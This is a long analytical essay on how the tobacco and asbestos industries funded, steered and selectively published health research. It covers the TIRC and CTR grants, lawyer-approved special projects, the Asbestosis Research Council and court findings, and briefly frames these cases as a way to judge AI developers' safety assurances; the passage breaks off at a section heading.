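# Industry-funded reassurance science in the tobacco and asbestos cases, and what it suggests for judging AI developers' assurances

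## Cigarettes, asbestos and the record of what the companies knew

Reassurance science is research or expert opinion that a product's maker pays for and uses to claim that the product is safe or its harm unproven. The two best-documented cases are cigarettes and asbestos. The manufacturers sold products that slowly killed very large numbers of people, paid scientists to study those products, and played down the danger in public for decades. Lawsuits later forced them to hand over internal letters and memoranda, so historians can compare what executives said publicly with what their staff had told them.

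Such a comparison is rarely possible. An assurance, meaning a public statement that a product or system is safe, controllable or not shown to be dangerous, usually comes without the files behind it, and regulators and customers have to judge it anyway. They now face this problem with AI developers, whose own employees do much of the research on whether their systems are safe. But outsiders can often see how an assurance was produced, including who paid for the studies and whether the unfavourable ones were published. Such a feature is a sign if it is more common when incentives, rather than evidence, drove the assurance. The tobacco and asbestos cases can help show which signs deserve weight, because it is now well established that cigarettes and asbestos dust kill.

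### Asbestos

Asbestos is a trade term for the fibrous forms of six minerals. Manufacturers valued their resistance to heat and used them in insulation, brake linings, cement and cloth. Chrysotile, or white asbestos, has flexible, curved fibres. The other five minerals are amphiboles, which have straight, brittle fibres and include crocidolite (blue) and amosite (brown). The finest fibrils have no smell or taste and are visible only under a microscope, as *Prevention of Occupational Hazards Due to Asbestos Exposure in Dentistry* notes, so a worker breathing them gets no warning. Chrysotile accounted for 95% of world asbestos use in the twentieth century, according to *The export of hazardous industries in 2015*, which helps explain why asbestos interests later spent millions on articles exonerating that fibre.

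Asbestosis was the first asbestos disease to be noticed. It scars the lungs and their lining, leaves people short of breath and can kill them. *Toward an Asbestos Ban in the United States* dates the first published descriptions to 1918, when an American radiology journal reported X-ray changes in 15 people who had worked around asbestos dust. American and Canadian insurers soon began refusing to cover asbestos workers, which suggests that people with money at stake believed the work was dangerous. In 1924 a British pathologist, W. E. Cooke, described the death of a 33-year-old woman who had worked on and off in asbestos plants since she was 13. The foreman of a weaving department in Massachusetts filed the first official American compensation claim in 1927, and the *Journal of the American Medical Association* ran an editorial on the disease the next year. By the 1930s nobody who followed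 the medical journals could reasonably doubt that asbestos dust scarred lungs.

The link between asbestos and lung cancer took longer to recognise. Richard Doll, the British epidemiologist who did much of the decisive work, recounted in a 1975 lecture, *Pott and the prospects for prevention*, that two American doctors, Lynch and Smith, found a lung cancer at the autopsy of a man with severe asbestosis in 1935, and hardly anyone took notice. *Asbestos, Smoking and Lung Cancer* describes three German papers of 1938 that took the idea further. It also describes Nordmann and Sorge's estimate that about 12% of asbestosis patients might develop lung cancer, and their experiment in which mice that inhaled chrysotile grew lung tumours. Germany made lung cancer with asbestosis a compensable disease in 1943.

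In Britain, Merewether reported in 1949 that 31 of 235 people who died with asbestosis had lung cancer (13.2%), against 91 of 6,884 who died with silicosis (1.3%), the scarring disease that stone dust causes. Both groups had dust-damaged lungs and had been autopsied, so neither scarring in general nor closer inspection could easily explain a tenfold gap. Gloyne's 1951 figures showed a smaller gap in the same direction, 14.1% against 6.9%. Doll then followed 113 men who had worked for at least 20 years in the dusty parts of one factory. Eleven died of lung cancer, compared with the 0.8 expected from national death rates. Doll thought this study, published in 1955, finally proved the connection between asbestos and lung cancer.

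Mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs or abdomen, came to light in South Africa. C. A. Sleggs, a physician in Kimberley, had patients with fluid around the lungs who did not respond to tuberculosis drugs. He noticed that they had all come from the same direction and sent them to Johannesburg, where doctors found 16 mesotheliomas by biopsy. In 1960 Wagner, Sleggs and Marchand published 33 cases, nearly all in people with a connection to the crocidolite asbestos mining country of the Cape. The disease is otherwise so rare that a few dozen cases were enough to show the link. In 1964 Irving Selikoff, a New York physician, led a conference that brought the full evidence on asbestos to a wide audience.

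Some of the companies' thinking survives in their letters. A 1978 news report that Common Dreams (2024) reposted quotes a 1935 exchange. The editor of the trade magazine *Asbestos* asked Sumner Simpson, president of the manufacturer Raybestos, for permission to run an article on asbestosis. "Always you have requested that for certain obvious reasons we publish nothing," she reminded him. Five days later Simpson wrote to Vandiver Brown, an attorney at Johns-Manville, that the magazine had been "very decent" about leaving out British articles, and that the less anyone said about asbestos the better.

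The charge about cancer is more serious. Lilienfeld (1991), in *The silence*, concluded that the industry and many of its insurers systematically developed evidence that asbestos causes cancer and then suppressed it. The usual example is the animal experiments that companies paid for at the Saranac Laboratory in New York State. *Dust diseases and the legacy of corporate manipulation of science and law* (2014), which draws on corporate papers and testimony from lawsuits, goes further and denies that there was ever a legitimate scientific dispute about asbestos and cancer. That seems right for the years after 1955 but too strong for the 1930s and 1940s. In Doll's account, the evidence progressed over twenty years from one disregarded autopsy to growing suspicion and then proof, and an honest doctor could have been unsure for much of that time. Some of the uncertainty may have lasted as long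 as it did because companies were withholding results.

### Cigarettes

Two American surgeons, Alton Ochsner and Michael DeBakey, linked smoking to lung cancer in 1939 (Braun, Klingelhöfer and colleagues, 2024, *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*). The evidence that changed minds came in 1950 from case-control studies, which ask people with a disease about their past and compare their answers with those of matched people without it. Ernst Wynder and Evarts Graham published one in the United States, and Doll and Austin Bradford Hill published another in Britain. In the British study, 2 of the 649 men with lung cancer had never smoked, compared with 27 of the 649 male patients with other diseases.

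In 1953 Wynder, Graham and Adele Croninger painted tar from cigarette smoke on the backs of mice, and 44% of the animals developed skin cancers. The experiment showed that the tar itself could produce tumours, though on mouse skin rather than in human lungs. This helped answer the objection that smokers might differ from non-smokers in some way other than smoking. Newspapers reported the experiment.

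Within weeks, in December 1953, the presidents of five cigarette companies met to plan a joint response, according to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit in *United States v. Philip Morris USA Inc.* (2009). They hired a public relations firm and agreed that none of them would advertise its brand as less likely to cause, in the firm's phrase, "you-know-what". On January 4, 1954, the companies ran full-page newspaper advertisements titled "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers". The advertisements announced a new research body, the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, and took the position that whether smoking harmed health was an open question, which the companies maintained for more than forty years.

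Ten years later, in 1964, the U.S. Surgeon General concluded in a report that smoking causes lung cancer in men. In *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc.*, Judge Gladys Kessler (2006) treated that report as the point at which scientists had reached a consensus. She wrote that the evidence grew between 1953 and 1964 but that no consensus yet existed, although the companies recognised internally where the evidence was heading.

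The pattern repeated with second-hand smoke. Lisa Bero, in *Tobacco industry manipulation of research*, dates the first major epidemiological studies linking other people's smoke to lung cancer, above all Takeshi Hirayama's in Japan, to 1981. In 1986 the Surgeon General and the National Academy of Sciences both accepted that second-hand smoke caused disease. The effect is much smaller than that of smoking itself, which makes it easier to explain away. A large European study of 1998 found a 16% increase in lung cancer risk among non-smokers married to smokers, whereas smokers' risk is many times that of non-smokers.

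| Period | Published evidence | What the companies knew | What they told the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asbestos, 1930s | Asbestosis is an established disease | Simpson and Brown discuss the British findings in letters that Common Dreams quotes | The American trade magazine prints nothing on asbestosis, at Simpson's request |
| Asbestos, 1940s to 1955 | Merewether, Gloyne and Doll tie asbestos to lung cancer | Companies and insurers have evidence of cancer and hold it back, in Lilienfeld's reading | Little; warnings to workers come late |
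| Asbestos, from 1960 | Wagner and colleagues tie asbestos to mesothelioma | British owners of South African mines understand asbestos disease well | From 1964, Johns-Manville labels warn that heavy inhalation "may be harmful", without mentioning cancer |
| Cigarettes, 1950 to 1954 | Case-control studies; tumours in mice | By 1953 executives see a need for joint action against the evidence, Kessler found | Smoking is "not a proven cause" of lung cancer and does no injury to health |
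| Cigarettes, 1963 to 1971 | Surgeon General's report, 1964 | Brown & Williamson's top lawyer calls nicotine "an addictive drug" (1963); Philip Morris's research chief tells its president of risks in pregnancy (1969) | The trade association calls for a "crusade for research" (1963); Philip Morris's president denies the risks in pregnancy on television (1971) |
| Second-hand smoke, from 1981 | Hirayama's study; official reports in 1986 | Industry consultants say that Hirayama's result is correct, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit noted | Advertisements say that the study contains a statistical error |

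The table's third column is better supported for tobacco than for asbestos. A trial tested the tobacco entries, while the asbestos entries rest on a few letters and historians' interpretations of them. It is also hard to establish that a company "knew" something, because a finding may sit in a laboratory report that the executive on television has never opened. The appeals judges doubted that a court could combine the knowledge of many employees into a corporate intention to deceive, so they looked at the people who had made or approved each statement. The tobacco evidence met this stricter standard. William Farone, a scientist at Philip Morris for eighteen years, testified that he never met a colleague there who denied that smoking causes disease, and that executives discussed how to respond to the evidence without questioning it. A vice president of the Tobacco Institute, the companies'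 lobbying arm, warned its president in writing that a court might one day find their basic position false or misleading.

### Why latency helped

Latency is the gap between exposure and illness. Asbestosis usually takes ten years or more to appear. Lung cancer commonly appears twenty or more years after the first cigarettes or the first job around asbestos dust, and mesothelioma often takes thirty to fifty years. In 2011, Justice Appleton wrote an Illinois appeals court's opinion in a case about the mesothelioma of Juanita Rodarmel, whose first husband had carried asbestos fibres home on his clothes between 1953 and 1956.

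Delays of this length make an assurance easy to give and hard to refute, often without anyone lying. A doctor who examined the staff of an asbestos factory eight years after it opened would find no excess of cancer. Most of the men who fell ill later had left by then, and deaths in other towns rarely reached the employer's records. Doll avoided this problem by counting only men who had worked in the dust for at least twenty years. The same study of recent recruits would have found no excess. Case-control studies also avoid it, because they start with people who are already sick and look back at their past exposure.

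Over decades, people are also exposed to other possible causes of disease. An asbestos worker with lung cancer, for example, had very often smoked. Products change too, so a manufacturer can respond to bad results by saying that they apply only to the old cigarette or the old dust levels, and nobody can disprove that for another twenty years. Cigarette companies relied partly on this argument to sell filtered and low-tar cigarettes, which they called "health reassurance" brands in their own papers. Companies also have an incentive to give such assurances, because sales come at once and claims for damages arrive, if at all, after the people who gave the assurances have retired.

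### Reassurance, error and fraud

Research counts as reassurance science because of who pays for it and how the payer uses the result, whether or not the result is wrong. Ordinary company research can have the same funding, but the firm uses it to design, make or check its product, and acts on whatever it finds. Tobacco companies did a good deal of this research, and did it well. Their scientists found that smokers of low-tar cigarettes make up for the missing nicotine by puffing more often and inhaling more deeply, so they take in as much tar as before. According to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit, the evidence at trial suggested that for some time the companies understood this better than health officials did. The companies kept the findings largely to themselves and told smokers the reverse in their advertising.

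Honest error is a false assurance from someone who believed it on reasonable grounds. A factory physician who told asbestos workers in 1936 that they need not fear cancer was wrong, but probably honest. Fraud, at the other extreme, is a legal finding about a state of mind. Under the statutes in the tobacco case, the government had to prove a scheme to deceive and a specific intent behind it. The judges accepted that intent could be inferred from circumstances, that reckless disregard for the truth was enough, and that a half-truth could qualify. They wrote that the companies would have had a better argument if the statements had been false by accident. Much reassurance science falls between honest error and fraud. The scientists may be sincere and the studies competent, but the sponsor decides which of these scientists to pay and which of these studies to advertise.

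Assurances also differ in what they assert. "It is safe" is a claim about the product, while "it is not proven harmful" is a claim about the evidence and can be true even of a product that is killing people. The Frank Statement contained both. The stronger claim was false, but the weaker one was at least arguable in 1954, if Kessler is right that scientists had not yet reached a consensus. The weaker claim is more convenient for a manufacturer because it commits the company to little and can remain defensible for decades when the harm takes that long to appear. Most people still take it to mean "safe", particularly when it comes from the company that ought to know.

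The tobacco companies argued that there was no scientific consensus on second-hand smoke before 1986, so their denials had been good-faith opinion. The appeals court replied that other scientists' opinions were irrelevant because the question was what the companies themselves knew. In 1980 a Philip Morris scientist had reviewed a paper on damage to non-smokers' airways, found "little to criticize" in it and thought it could be very damaging to the industry. The court's distinction seems right. Saying "not proven" is fair when speaker and listener have the same evidence, but it misleads when the speaker is withholding some.

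### How the papers came out, and what is missing from them

The asbestos letters came out in the 1970s, when sick workers sued, through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which a party must hand over internal documents. The tobacco papers came later and in far greater numbers. Bero recounts that whistle-blowers circulated some in the mid-1990s. In 1998 the tobacco companies settled a suit by the State of Minnesota and a health insurer, then signed the Master Settlement Agreement with 46 states, and the two settlements made millions of documents public. The University of California, San Francisco keeps them in a searchable online archive. The asbestos papers have no comparable archive and are scattered among the exhibits of many lawsuits, though historians have put a good number online.

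The judgment in *United States v. Philip Morris* is the fullest official review of the tobacco papers. In September 1999 the federal government sued nine manufacturers and two of their joint organisations under a racketeering law that Congress had written for use against organised crime. The trial, held without a jury, began in September 2004 and lasted nine months. Judge Kessler heard 84 witnesses in person, took written testimony from 162 and admitted almost 14,000 exhibits. Her opinion of August 17, 2006 is more than 1,600 pages long.

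She found that the companies had run a scheme to defraud smokers. They had falsely denied that smoking harms health, that nicotine is addictive, that they designed cigarettes to keep people addicted, that they marketed to the young and that second-hand smoke causes disease. They had also passed off light and low-tar cigarettes as less dangerous, and had suppressed documents and research. She rejected the accusation that the companies had deliberately held back feasible designs for less hazardous cigarettes, because the government had not proved it. This makes her other findings somewhat more credible, since it shows that she weighed the charges separately. The appeals court upheld most of the judgment in 2009, but it could overturn findings of fact only for clear error, so its agreement is weaker evidence than the same findings from a second trial would have been. The Supreme Court declined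 to hear the case in 2010.

The remedies required the companies to publish corrective statements and to keep the documents they produced in American health lawsuits open to the public for 15 years, according to Tobacco Control Laws' *United States v. Philip Morris USA, et al*. The companies did not have to repay profits, which the appeals court had ruled out. They fought against displaying the corrections at shop counters for 16 years; signs went up in nearly 200,000 shops in October 2023, according to Tobacco Control Laws' *United States v. Philip Morris USA Inc., et al*.

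The archive is large, but it came out of litigation, and some papers never reached it. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Litigation Against Tobacco Companies* records that eleven senior people at Philip Morris broke an order to preserve documents, for which the court fined the company $2.75 million. Lawyers at Brown & Williamson screened scientific reports so that legal privilege would shield them from discovery. Both practices keep incriminating material out of the archive, so it may understate what the companies knew.

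Other distortions run in the opposite direction. Plaintiffs' lawyers look for damning sentences and have no reason to copy the routine memoranda around them, and many of the scholars who know these papers best have read them as paid experts for one side. The tobacco collection is large enough for anyone to check the context of a notorious quotation, which gives some protection, but in the asbestos cases the quotation is often all that is available.

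Bero points out that no comparable record exists for most industries, because courts open the files of firms whose products have already hurt people. The archives therefore show in detail how two industries with deadly products handled their science, but they contain almost nothing on how often a company with a safe product also funds friendly professors or lets its lawyers read the drafts. Without some idea of that rate, it is hard to say how much suspicion such habits deserve.

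## Who paid for the research and who controlled it

Company funding is a weak warning sign on its own, though it is the one people look for first. Makers of safe products pay for research too. Drug companies pay for most of the trials that regulators require, and chemical companies do most of the safety testing of industrial chemicals, as Holman and Bruner (2017) note in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection*. Rejecting every sponsored study would leave very little evidence about the safety of medicines.

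A sponsor's control over research is more informative than its funding. Some sponsors only provide money. Others influence which questions scientists ask by choosing the projects or the people. Still others control the results through a right to see, change or stop a paper before publication. The companies that paid for the asbestos experiments at the Saranac Laboratory had this right under their contract. A sponsor can have one kind of control without the other. For example, the cigarette companies' main research body left its ordinary grantees free to publish their findings, and the companies still got much of what they wanted from it.

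### The Frank Statement and the founding of the TIRC

The cigarette companies' public relations firm was Hill and Knowlton. Braun and colleagues recount that its head, John W. Hill, persuaded the company presidents that they would do better to support science than to shun it. In January 1954, seven cigarette makers and seven other tobacco businesses, including growers' and warehouse associations, founded the Tobacco Industry Research Committee (TIRC). Hill and Knowlton ran it for the first few years. Science's *Tobacco Money Lights Up a Debate* (1996) quotes a memo in which the firm wrote that the purpose of any activity at that stage was "reassurance of the public".

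The Frank Statement, which announced the committee, ran in more than 400 newspapers and reached an estimated 43 million Americans, according to *TIRC Announced*, an archive copy of the advertisement with notes from a later lawsuit. The text, which PBS reproduced, attributed four claims to unnamed "distinguished authorities": that research pointed to many possible causes of lung cancer, that the authorities did not agree on the cause, that there was no proof smoking was a cause, and that the statistics could just as well implicate other aspects of modern life. The companies also accepted an interest in people's health as a responsibility "paramount to every other consideration in our business".

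In *A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers* (1954), the tobacco companies pledged to support research into "all phases of tobacco use and health", on top of what each was already spending, and to set up a joint group to do so. They also promised to put a scientist of national repute in charge and appoint an advisory board of scientists with no stake in the industry. The last promise concerned control, since it meant that disinterested people would decide how to spend the companies' money.

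Formally, they kept it. The first scientific director, Clarence Cook Little, was a distinguished geneticist who had run the forerunner of the American Cancer Society for sixteen years. The advisory board, which he already sat on, chose him unanimously. But Little had made his name with the idea that heredity plays a part in cancer, so he was likely to be interested in causes other than tobacco, whoever paid his salary. His associate director, Robert Hockett, came from the Sugar Research Foundation, which the sugar industry had formed in 1943 to fund research supporting its position, according to *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda*.

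### Grants that scientists chose

In January 1964 the TIRC became the Council for Tobacco Research (CTR). Its last scientific director, Harmon McAllister, described its workings in detail as a witness for the companies in *Joint Defendants' Direct Examination of Harmon McAllister, Ph.D.* (2005). By then he was a paid consultant to the CTR and had testified at seven trials, so he was hardly neutral, but he took his figures from the CTR's own files.

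By the 1990s, a researcher at a university or hospital applied for a grant by sending in a short proposal, which three members of the Scientific Advisory Board read. If they rated it well, the researcher wrote a full application. Two members reviewed this in detail, the whole board discussed it, and each member scored it from 1 to 5 in a secret ballot. The scientific director then funded the applications with the best average scores, adjusting slightly to balance fields. No board member had worked for a tobacco company. Peter Vogt, a cancer virologist on the board, told Science that the board was comparable to any review panel at the National Institutes of Health, the American government's medical research agency.

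From 1954 to 1999 the CTR made 1,335 of these grants to about 1,200 scientists. It spent about $317 million on the grants and on some contracts, fellowships and conferences, and the work led to at least 6,400 publications.

Most of the money went to basic biology, such as cancer genes, cell receptors and immunology. The CTR's president, James Glenn, told Congress in 1994 that no more than 10% of the grants concerned smoking or tobacco. McAllister replied that Glenn had meant only experiments with smoke and comparisons of smokers with non-smokers. He argued that scientists had to learn how cells become cancerous before they could learn how smoke causes cancer. That is true, and one grantee worked on a gene that later research tied to smokers' lung cancers. But studies of this sort can go on for decades without giving anyone a reason to stop smoking. McAllister, the companies' own witness,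 added that scientists had done the more direct kind of study long ago. This was awkward for the companies, which for most of those years had told the public that the question was still open.

One large exception was the roughly $12 million the CTR spent in the 1970s and early 1980s on contracts with a single laboratory, much of it for large experiments in which animals inhaled cigarette smoke. The president of American Tobacco, Robert Heimann, objected in 1977 that contract research broke the promise of independent science. The CTR's chairman answered that the advisory board reviewed contracts just as it reviewed grants. Heimann may have been sincere, but the research he objected to was the part of the programme that tested the product most directly.

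Company scientists also had views on what the CTR should not study. In March 1980 a Dr. Seligman at Philip Morris sent a colleague at Lorillard a list of "subjects to be avoided", which included new tests for whether substances cause cancer and attempts to relate human disease to smoking. McAllister testified that, as far as he could determine, the CTR had never received the letter, and that it had gone on funding work on both subjects. If so, the letter is good evidence that Philip Morris wanted the CTR to avoid these subjects, but poor evidence that the CTR complied.

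The separation between the companies and the grants was incomplete. In 1978 the CTR's directors, who represented the companies, authorised its lawyers to check that research projects stayed within its legal powers. For several years afterwards, lawyers who also worked for one or more of the companies reviewed some of the grant applications. From the start, the CTR also refused to fund research on cigarette design or on whether one brand did more harm than another, which smokers might well have wanted to know, because it had to stay within antitrust law.

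### Special projects that lawyers approved

From 1966 the CTR also paid for special projects, which bypassed the advisory board. According to a handwritten procedure in the CTR's files, someone brought it a proposal, and the scientific director appraised it. The same person then had to get approval from the participating companies' general counsel (their chief lawyers). Once the lawyers had agreed, the CTR wrote to the scientist and passed on the money.

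Spending of this kind reached about $18 million by 1990, just under 6% of what the regular programme spent. Science counted 139 projects and McAllister 120. The CTR left the projects out of its annual reports and press releases, but they appeared in its tax returns, and scientists acknowledged them in more than 100 articles and presentations.

In 1992 a federal judge, H. Lee Sarokin, wrote that the ordinary grants were "generally unrelated to the core health issues", while the special projects were directly relevant to them. So the companies let independent scientists award grants for research unlikely to hurt sales, and had lawyers approve the research that might. *Lawyer control of the tobacco industry's external research program* (1995), a study of leaked papers from Brown & Williamson and other sources, found that scientific merit played little role in the choice of outside projects.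 That finding cannot apply to the advisory board's grants if McAllister's account of them is even roughly right, but it fits the special projects well. A Brown & Williamson lawyer, Ernest Pepples, wrote in 1978 that some special projects were meant to find scientists who might testify for the industry.

Lawyers approved the special projects and could choose the question and the scientist, but this did not guarantee results that favoured the industry. Alvan Feinstein of Yale, a special-projects recipient, published evidence that the link between smoking and lung cancer was not an artefact of biased interviewing, which removed one of the industry's possible excuses. Lars Friberg in Stockholm used his funding to analyse records of Swedish twins and reported strong correlations between smoking and both lung cancer and heart disease. Surgeons General cited 21 publications from special projects.

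The largest sum, $5.8 million between 1968 and 1990, went to Theodor Sterling, a Canadian epidemiologist who criticised the statistics on lung cancer and second-hand smoke. Sterling told Science that his investigations had been entirely independent and that until recently he had had "no idea" that they were special projects or that lawyers were involved. He may well not have known about the lawyers. His claim not to have known about the "special projects" label is harder to explain, since McAllister testified that the CTR's letters told all recipients to use it when crediting the money.

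### How the companies used good science

The companies' main defence of the CTR was the quality of its research. The Surgeon General's 1964 report cited 38 publications that the TIRC had supported, and later reports cited CTR-funded work about 450 times. Several grantees won Nobel Prizes. Harold Varmus, who went on to head the National Institutes of Health, took CTR money in the 1980s for his work on cancer genes.

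All of this appears to be true, and it answers the charge that the CTR funded worthless research, but critics were making a different charge. Warner (1991) argued in *Tobacco industry scientific advisors* that the industry benefited even though independent scientists chose the grants, because a respectable programme suggested that there was something left to find out. The companies used it that way. In 1990, after fifth-graders had written to R.J. Reynolds about the dangers of smoking, the company sent a school principal a letter. In it, the company described the founding of the CTR as a sincere attempt to find out what harm smoking might do, and claimed that scientists did not know what caused the diseases in question. In 1994 a committee at Massachusetts General Hospital found that the companies were naming CTR grantees and board members in their defence against lawsuits over smokers' deaths.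 The hospital then barred its researchers from taking the money.

The CTR could also fund a study, allow its publication and then publicly play down its findings. In 1979 Gary Friedman, an epidemiologist in California, published CTR-funded findings that smokers had more heart disease than non-smokers. The CTR issued a press release stressing that his paper had not suggested cause and effect. Friedman thought it too strong to say that the CTR had trashed him, but he called the release inappropriate for a supposedly unbiased funder.

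Cummings, Sciandra and colleagues (1991), in *What scientists funded by the tobacco industry believe about the hazards*, surveyed CTR-funded scientists and found that the vast majority thought smoking was an addiction that causes serious and often fatal disease. Time's *Smoke Gets In Their Eyes* reported that 93% strongly believed that smoking caused most deaths from lung cancer. Some respondents may have wanted to distance themselves from an embarrassing sponsor, but a great many would have had to misstate their views to overturn a majority this large. The industry replied that it sponsored research without regard to results. Three years later Glenn, as the CTR's president, told Congress that no one had been able to demonstrate that smoking in itself "causes any diseases".

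The survey therefore supports the grantees' claim that nobody had bought their opinions. It also counts against the companies, which kept citing these scientists as evidence that the question was open, even though hardly any of the scientists thought it was.

The tobacco industry used a separate body for second-hand smoke, the Center for Indoor Air Research, which paid out about $20 million in the five years to 1996. Some of its money went to distraction research, which is sound work on other causes of a harm, funded by a company to draw attention away from its product. *Tobacco Industry Efforts to Respond to Smoke-Free Policies in Multi-Unit Housing* reports that Philip Morris was attributing children's breathing problems to damp, infections and cooking with gas, and that the Center funded research on asthma and allergy that supported this view. Damp homes do make asthma worse, so a researcher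 could take this money and report only true findings. *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community?* records that the 1998 settlement with the states closed both the Center and the CTR, and that Judge Kessler's 2006 ruling barred the companies from recreating them.

### The Asbestosis Research Council

The British asbestos industry kept tighter control of results. In 1957 its three leading companies, Turner & Newall, Cape Asbestos and British Belting & Asbestos, founded the Asbestosis Research Council in response to rising deaths from asbestosis and cancer, as Tweedale (2000) recounts in *Science or public relations?*. Its budget grew from £4,100 in 1957 to £230,000 in 1982, about an eightfold increase after inflation. The Council funded research at universities and institutes that produced several hundred papers.

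The Asbestosis Research Council's scientists officially had complete academic freedom to publish. By 1963, however, every member company had to approve each paper, according to Barry Castleman, a historian of the industry quoted in Kazan-Allen's *The Asbestosis Research Council*. Researchers submitted their manuscripts, made the changes the Council asked for, and waited for approval from a research committee and then a management committee. Kazan-Allen campaigns against asbestos and Castleman has testified for many asbestos victims, so neither is neutral. But Tweedale, a business historian, similarly wrote that the Council "was run by industrialists and not by scientists".

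On this evidence the Council's papers deserve less trust than research funded by the CTR, although the CTR is far more notorious. If a CTR grantee published nothing alarming about smoking, the most likely reason was that the grant was for research on something else. But readers of the Council's papers could not tell whether its researchers had found nothing alarming about asbestos or a committee had removed what they found. The name "Asbestosis Research Council" also lent it credibility by sounding official and medical. From the 1970s the Council used that name on safety guides, including a leaflet on spraying asbestos, which Tweedale says the Council knew produced dust far above the official limits.

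### Industrial selection

A sponsor can also bias a whole field without altering any paper. It can do this by funding honest scientists whose methods already tend to give favourable results, which Holman and Bruner call industrial selection. In their example, some cardiologists in the late 1970s hoped that drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats would prevent heart attacks. Bernard Lown at Harvard had proposed the idea, but he was wary of the drugs, and his group tested them by counting deaths, which takes years. Two other cardiologists, Morganroth and Winkle, counted irregular heartbeats, which takes days or weeks.

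Drug companies funded Winkle and Morganroth, the two researchers who counted heartbeats. When Winkle noticed that the drugs might have deadly side effects and began to test them more rigorously, the companies cancelled his contracts. Morganroth kept his funding, published prolifically and became influential, and by the mid-1980s researchers with no industry money were also using heartbeats as their measure. In 1989 a large randomised trial that counted deaths reported that the drugs increased them. By one estimate, the drugs had killed tens of thousands of people or more. Nobody had bribed Morganroth, who held the same views before and after the companies hired him.

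Holman and Bruner built a computer model to check that such a thing could happen with no corruption at all, even of the unconscious kind. It works like this:

1. Twenty scientists compare a drug with no treatment. Patients do well 50% of the time without the drug and 45% of the time with it, so the drug is harmful, but the scientists do not know that.
2. Each scientist has a method of measuring success, which may flatter the drug or do it an injustice. The model draws the success rate that a scientist's method will show at random from a bell curve around the true rate. The wider the curve, the more the methods differ.
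3. In each round the scientists run 50 to 100 trials apiece of whichever option they think better. They share the results with colleagues and revise their beliefs by Bayes's rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence.
4. A company picks out the scientists whose methods show the drug doing clearly better than it does, say above 48%, and pays for them to run more trials. It changes nothing else about them.
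5. Now and then a scientist leaves and a newcomer copies somebody's method. The chance of copying any one scientist is that scientist's share of all the trials that the others in the field are running.

The last two steps together cause the damage. A scientist who runs 75 trials a round and gets company funding for another 100 is 2.3 times as likely to train the newcomer as an equally able colleague without the money. Over many rounds, the method that favors the company spreads. In the simulations, the more the company paid, the less often scientists settled on the right answer. When all the scientists started with the same method, the company had nobody to select and its money did no harm.

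Public funding made matters worse when a government agency funded the most productive scientists, because the company had already made the scientists it favoured more productive. Public funding helped only when the agency ignored industry-funded trials. This result is a reason not to treat a government grant as proof of independence. In the tobacco trial, the companies' witness relied on the fact that many special-projects scientists also had federal funding.

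The model shows that industrial selection is possible, but not how common it is. Its simulated scientists never examine one another's methods, and they cannot run a better trial, as cardiologists eventually did. Several industry-funded researchers helped lead that trial. Even without a company, the simulated fields often reached the wrong conclusion when methods differed widely, so the sponsor does not deserve all the blame.

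The tobacco record fits the model only partly. CTR grants did not persuade biologists that smoking was safe, as the survey shows. By then the evidence from different methods agreed too well for the industry to find a sizable group of honest dissenters to fund. The special projects look more like selection. Sterling said that his work was independent, and Hans Selye, whose research on stress the companies also supported, was famous long before they paid him. Both could have been sincere. A sponsor that wants doubt can fund sincere doubters without corrupting them, so a scientist's honest statement that "the money never influenced me" does little to answer the worry that funding skewed the field as a whole.

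### Two hard cases

Industry funding is not a reliable sign of a bad assurance, as the Health Effects Institute in Boston shows. The institute studies the health effects of air pollution, and since 1980 it has drawn about half of its core funding from vehicle makers and the other half from the U.S. Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). A committee of scientists, not the sponsors, chooses the studies. A second committee that had no part in the choice reviews the results, and the institute publishes them regardless of whom they favor.

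The institute's hardest test concerned two studies from the 1990s. Harvard researchers had followed about 8,000 adults in six American cities and found that the death rate was 26% higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted. A second study, which used American Cancer Society data on more than half a million people, found a 17% gap between the most and least polluted areas. When the EPA relied on this work for its 1997 limits on fine particles, industry groups and their allies in Congress demanded the raw data. Harvard instead asked the institute to arrange an independent reanalysis. Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa led a team that audited the records, recalculated the results and tested many other explanations. In 2000 the team reported gaps of 28% and 18%, close to the original findings.

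Vehicle makers provided half the money and stood to lose from an unfavourable finding, yet the finding went against them. The funding arrangement probably explains this better than their good intentions do. Each sponsor's opponent paid the other half, and neither sponsor could choose the scientists or withhold the report. Vehicle makers also had less at stake than cigarette makers once did, because power stations and factories produce much of the fine dust and a carmaker can sell a cleaner car.

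The Foundation for a Smoke-Free World is harder to judge. Philip Morris International announced in 2017 that it would give the new foundation about $80 million a year for twelve years. Derek Yach, who had earlier led the World Health Organization's work on tobacco, became its president. Under the foundation's rules, the company had no say over grants or publications. The World Health Organization still refused to work with the foundation and urged governments to refuse too.

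That looks harsh if control over results is the only concern, but the company had no need to interfere with individual grants because the foundation's purpose already suited it. Much of the research concerned moving smokers to less harmful nicotine products, and Philip Morris International was by then staking its future on a device that heats tobacco without burning it. The foundation also depended on a single donor, with no opposing sponsor like the Health Effects Institute has. In 2018, its first full year, it spent more on communications than on research grants, as the old Hill and Knowlton memo might have led one to expect. The company and the foundation ended their arrangement in 2023 with a final payment of $122.5 million, and the foundation later renamed itself Global Action to End Smoking.

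The signs here are nearly as bad as they were for the TIRC, yet the foundation's central claim may be right. Scientists who take no tobacco money have also found that smokers who switch completely to products that do not burn tobacco take in much smaller amounts of many toxic substances. It will take decades to establish whether these smokers later have less cancer.

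## Findings withheld and findings published

A sponsor that controls research results can mislead people without altering any data, by choosing which results they see. Selective publication means releasing favourable findings and withholding, delaying or editing unfavourable ones. The contract may let the sponsor veto publication. The sponsor may also ask the scientists to delete a passage from a draft, or delay publication until the people involved have died or changed jobs. It may move risky experiments abroad, where American courts and reporters are less likely to find them.

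An unpublished study is weak evidence of concealment by itself, because scientists leave a lot of honest work unpublished when it is dull or goes wrong. Journal editors favor striking results, so a finding of harm should be easier to publish than a finding of no harm. It is more suspicious when a company has published its reassuring studies and withheld the alarming ones, but outsiders can rarely check this without the company's files.

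### The Saranac mice

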